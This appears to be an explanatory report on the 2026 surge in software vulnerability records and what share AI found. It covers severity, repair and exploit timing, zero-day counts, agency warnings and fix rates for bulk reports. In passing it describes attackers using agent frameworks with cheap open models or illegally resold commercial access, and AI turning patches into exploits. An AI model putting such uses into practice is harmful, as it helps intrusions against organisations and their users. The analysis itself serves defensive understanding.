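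The flaws are also more serious on average. The share rated high or critical (at least 7 on the standard ten-point scale) rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July to October 2026. A change in who issues records doesn't explain the increase. With the mix of issuers held at its 2025 level, the share rose from 38% in 2023 to 42% in 2024, 46% in 2025 and 57% in July to October 2026, so an existing trend sped up.

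Severe flaws at least ten years old appeared 6 to 11 times as often per month as in 2025. Most of that increase followed the overall rise in records, and outside the Linux kernel the age of a flaw is known for only 2% to 3% of records. Some practitioners expect the surge to end once AI has searched all the existing code. That would happen if flaws are scarce, but if they are plentiful, each repair barely reduces the number left. An older study found fewer flaws in OpenBSD after years of audits, yet Claude Mythos Preview still found one there that was 27 years old. Lbath and colleagues saw no sign that flaws were running out in the code they could date.

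### How many of the flaws did AI find?

Only 2,290 of the 2026 records list an AI system as the finder, up from 268 in all of 2025. That is 2.4% to 2.8% of the records in each quarter. Even if nobody would otherwise have found any of these flaws, they would account for less than 5% of the increase.

The true share of flaws found by AI is probably higher, because most records name no tool. In 2026, only 43% named any finder. Among those records, the AI share is at most about 6%, but some people who used an AI model may have credited only themselves. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports two more reasons that Google's researchers give for an undercount. CVE records have no standard label for AI discovery, and companies that run software as an online service often fix a flaw without requesting a record.

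The 2% to 3% is therefore a lower bound, and nobody has a good upper bound. The timing and the rise in makers' own records fit the view that AI caused much of the surge, but the share of records that name AI stayed almost flat through 2026 while the total nearly quadrupled. If AI were behind most of the new records and people credited it as often as before, that share should have grown. Makers that search their own code may seldom credit a tool, or other causes may also have contributed.

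Analyses of the records also differ on how serious AI's findings are. Google judged that half of the flaws AI had probably discovered would let an attacker run programs on someone else's machine, compared with 26% of other flaws. Lbath and colleagues compared AI-credited records with other records from the same issuers and found that about the same share in both groups was rated high or critical. Both results can be right if people mostly point their agents at software where any flaw is likely to be serious, and Google's researchers offer a similar explanation.

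### Repairs and attacks at the usual speed

The Zero Day Initiative has the longest consistent record of repair times. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 of its advisories and found that the median repair time had stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year since 2016. The median for the latest quarter was 148 days, but the data covered only six weeks and 28 fixed flaws. Chrome's median repair time for flaws reported by outsiders fell slightly, from 50 days in 2020–2023 to between 36 and 45 days in 2026.

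The median can stay steady while a backlog grows, because it leaves out flaws that nobody has fixed. The Initiative's 120-day deadline for makers may also keep the median steady. None of the sampled advisories credits an AI system. The series is good evidence that the surge has not slowed ordinary repairs, but it provides little evidence about how makers handle AI findings.

To track attacks, Lbath and colleagues used a catalogue kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CISA adds a flaw once it has reliable evidence that attackers have exploited it. Among flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of their CVE record, the median time from record to listing was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Each year, CISA listed 24% to 30% of these flaws on or before the day of the record, with no trend. Public exploit code appeared a little later in 2026, a median of five days after the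 record, compared with one or two days from 2020 to 2025.

At two to five days, these delays had little room to shrink, even though models had turned patches into exploits within hours in laboratory tests. CISA's listing date also marks when the agency had its evidence, not when the first attack took place. The 2026 figures stop with flaws published in mid-July because the study followed each flaw for at least 104 days.

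### More flaws exploited

Google's researchers recorded 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose from about 11 to about 18. The number of exploited flaws that Google rates as high risk rose from 28 in all of 2025 to 75 in the first eight months of 2026.

Exploitation is still rare. Google saw attackers use about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026. But disclosure can set off attacks quickly. An AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of the announcement. Five more groups followed within the week.

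Google Threat Intelligence Group separately tracks zero-days, which it defines as flaws that attackers exploited before a patch was publicly available. Otto reports 22 zero-days in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The monthly rate had been fairly stable for years. TechRadar's *Google reveals huge number of zero-days patched in 2025* gives totals of 100 for 2023 and 78 for 2024, or about eight and seven per month.

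August therefore stands out, but it is only one month. If the average of 11 includes August, as Markovic's account of the data suggests, the first seven months averaged about nine, hardly more than in 2025. Google also revises its numbers as it learns of past incidents. A zero-day enters the count only if somebody notices the attack, so better detection would also raise the count.

Most of this growth seems to have come from N-days. Of the roughly 18 flaws exploited each month, 11 were zero-days and about seven were N-days. In 2025, the monthly figure was 11 exploited flaws, of which eight were zero-days and about three were N-days. Google's researchers think attackers may find it easier to have AI analyse patches and announcements than to look for new flaws. exploit_agent, which Google described in November, works this way, but we can't tell from the counts which tools the other attackers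 used.

### Do attacks now come before patches?

The security company Mandiant has measured the average time from a patch to the first attack it observed. The average was 63 days in 2018 and 2019, 5 days in 2023 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. A negative figure means that, on average, the attack came a week *before* the patch. This seems to contradict the steady delay in CISA's catalogue, but the two measures differ in almost every respect:

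| Measure | Runs from | Runs to | Result | Latest flaws covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's catalogue | CVE record | Listing as exploited | Median of 2 to 5 days every year since 2022 | Mid-July 2026 |
| Mandiant's estimate | Patch | First observed attack | Mean of 63 days, then 5, then −7 | 2025 |
| Google's zero-day count | No delay measured | No delay measured | 8 a month in 2025, 22 in August 2026 | August 2026 |

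Mandiant reports a mean, which a few extreme cases can move a long way. Suppose attackers exploit nine flaws three days after the patch and a tenth flaw 97 days before it. The mean is then:

(9 × 3 − 97) ÷ 10 = −7 days

The median is still three days, and nine of the ten attacks came after the patch. Mandiant's estimate therefore doesn't show that most attacks now come before patches. It is also weak evidence about the effect of AI, because nearly all of the drop had happened by 2023, before language models were finding flaws in real software.

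Google's count is also consistent with CISA's catalogue. If attackers exploit twice as many flaws but take as long over each one as before, the count doubles and the median time stays the same. The August jump also came after the last flaws that Lbath and colleagues could follow. Together, the three measures suggest that attackers were exploiting more flaws by the summer of 2026, but not starting noticeably sooner on a typical one.

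### The warnings of autumn 2026

British officials changed their account of attacks within a few weeks. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. On 3 November, the head of the National Cyber Security Centre warned that an "unprecedented rise" in attacks was coming. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had still not seen exploitation grow in step with the number of flaws.

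Three weeks later the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Organisations in several sectors had reported attackers using agent frameworks built for security testing, mainly ARTEX. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency attributed the attacks' low cost largely to free frameworks combined with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. An attacker who buys resold access doesn't have to pass a developer's identity check.

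The agency added that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited were new. Its examples include a forgotten access key and an unprotected interface between programs, which an agent can find in minutes. This helps explain why the records stayed steady despite the November warning. A key left in a public file is one company's mistake rather than a flaw in a product, so it normally gets no CVE record. Attacks that rely on such keys would not appear in CISA's catalogue or in Google's count of zero-days, however common they became.

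The agency did not publish a number. Japan did, and the increase there was very steep. The country's Personal Information Protection Commission, in *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向*, a summary of recent leaks of personal data, gives the number of reports of unauthorised access it received each month:

| Month (2026) | Reports |
|---|---|
| April | 166 |
| May | 163 |
| June | 185 |
| July | 212 |
| August | 235 |
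| September | 303 |
| October, first 16 days | 830 |

The October figure is about 52 reports a day, five times the September rate. The commission received 1,256 reports in the whole previous fiscal year, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). The table leaves out financial and telecommunications companies, which report to other authorities.

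There were probably fewer separate break-ins than reports. A company and the contractor that holds its data may both report the same incident, so one break-in at a contractor with many clients could produce dozens of reports. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) suggests that breaches through contractors have become much more common. The figures are also preliminary, and they are based on the date of the report, which may come well after the attack. Still, double reporting was possible in September too, and it is unlikely to explain a fivefold jump on its own.

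It is much less clear how much of the jump is due to AI. *Double Trouble* (2026), from the news site Nippon.com, describes many of the attacks as powered by AI tools, but the commission's summary does not mention AI. Security companies have linked agent frameworks to a few dozen named or counted targets in Japan, far fewer than 830.

The FBI has issued similar warnings. On 5 December, it warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*. The FBI had already said that both criminals and state-backed groups were using ARTEX.

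These warnings cover a period that the study by Lbath and colleagues largely misses. Its CVE records run to the end of October, but its measure of attack speed only includes flaws up to mid-July. Its finding that attacks had not become faster could therefore have been out of date by December, even if it was right for the summer. When the study appeared in November, Lbath and colleagues knew of no source that attributed a measurable share of intrusions to AI agents. The British warning is the strongest official evidence of a recent rise, but it does not include a figure for that share either.

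### Which reports lead to repairs

Finding more flaws helps defenders only if somebody repairs them. Lbath and colleagues compared programmes by how their reports reach the people who own the code:

| How reports arrive | Programme | Reported | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the owner's own workflow | OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| Selected and checked | Project Zero, 2019 to 2021 | 376 | 351 | 93% |
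| Selected and checked | Big Sleep | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| Selected and checked | Fuzzing Brain | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| In bulk | syzbot, within 90 days | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
| In bulk | Anthropic, after review by an outside firm | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| In bulk | Patch the Planet | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| In bulk | XBOW on HackerOne | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |
| In bulk | Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

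Owners fixed 58% to 94% of the flaws in selected reports, but only 5% to 26% of those that arrived in bulk. AI did not create this gap, since syzbot, which fuzzes the Linux kernel, had low fix rates before language models were any good at finding flaws. OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects, also predates such models. It sent more reports than all the other programmes combined, and developers still fixed most of the flaws. Developers can evidently manage large numbers of reports that arrive through a system they already use.

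The comparison can't show that the way reports were sent caused the difference, because the programmes had different targets and their reports differed in accuracy, severity and age. Some of Anthropic's were only weeks old, while Project Zero's had been open for months or years. A programme with a low share of fixed reports can also bring a large benefit. The three recent bulk efforts by Anthropic and Patch the Planet led to 1,135 fixes, compared with 82 for Big Sleep. They also left about 6,000 reports without a fix, though some of those describe minor problems or none at all.

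Leaving a reported flaw unfixed used to be a modest risk, because other people seldom found the same flaw. An older estimate was that outsiders rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. The rate may now be much higher, since anyone with a similar AI model can search the same code. In October 2026 three parties reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the planned announcement. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as if it were already public.

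### Who gains?

Companies that can search, repair and update their own software have gained the most, because they can find flaws before outsiders do and write the patches themselves. The head of Britain's cybersecurity agency said that major suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. A volunteer project may receive equally good reports but have nobody free to deal with them, so the surge is more of a danger to its users.

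Attackers benefit when repairs are late. Lbath and colleagues cite a finding by the telecommunications company Verizon that organisations had fully repaired only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. More patches also mean more N-days (flaws that are already public) on machines that install them late. Finding flaws faster can therefore make an organisation that installs patches slowly less safe, even as the software itself improves.

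Dave Chismon of the British agency expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now, because companies can't yet rely on AI systems to defend a network unattended. Anthropic expects defenders to gain the advantage over time. Both forecasts could be right, and the autumn warnings fit Chismon's better. But the agents in those attacks were noisy and mostly exploited familiar weaknesses, and the agency says standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw. An organisation that installs updates automatically and removes forgotten keys is already protected against most of these attacks.
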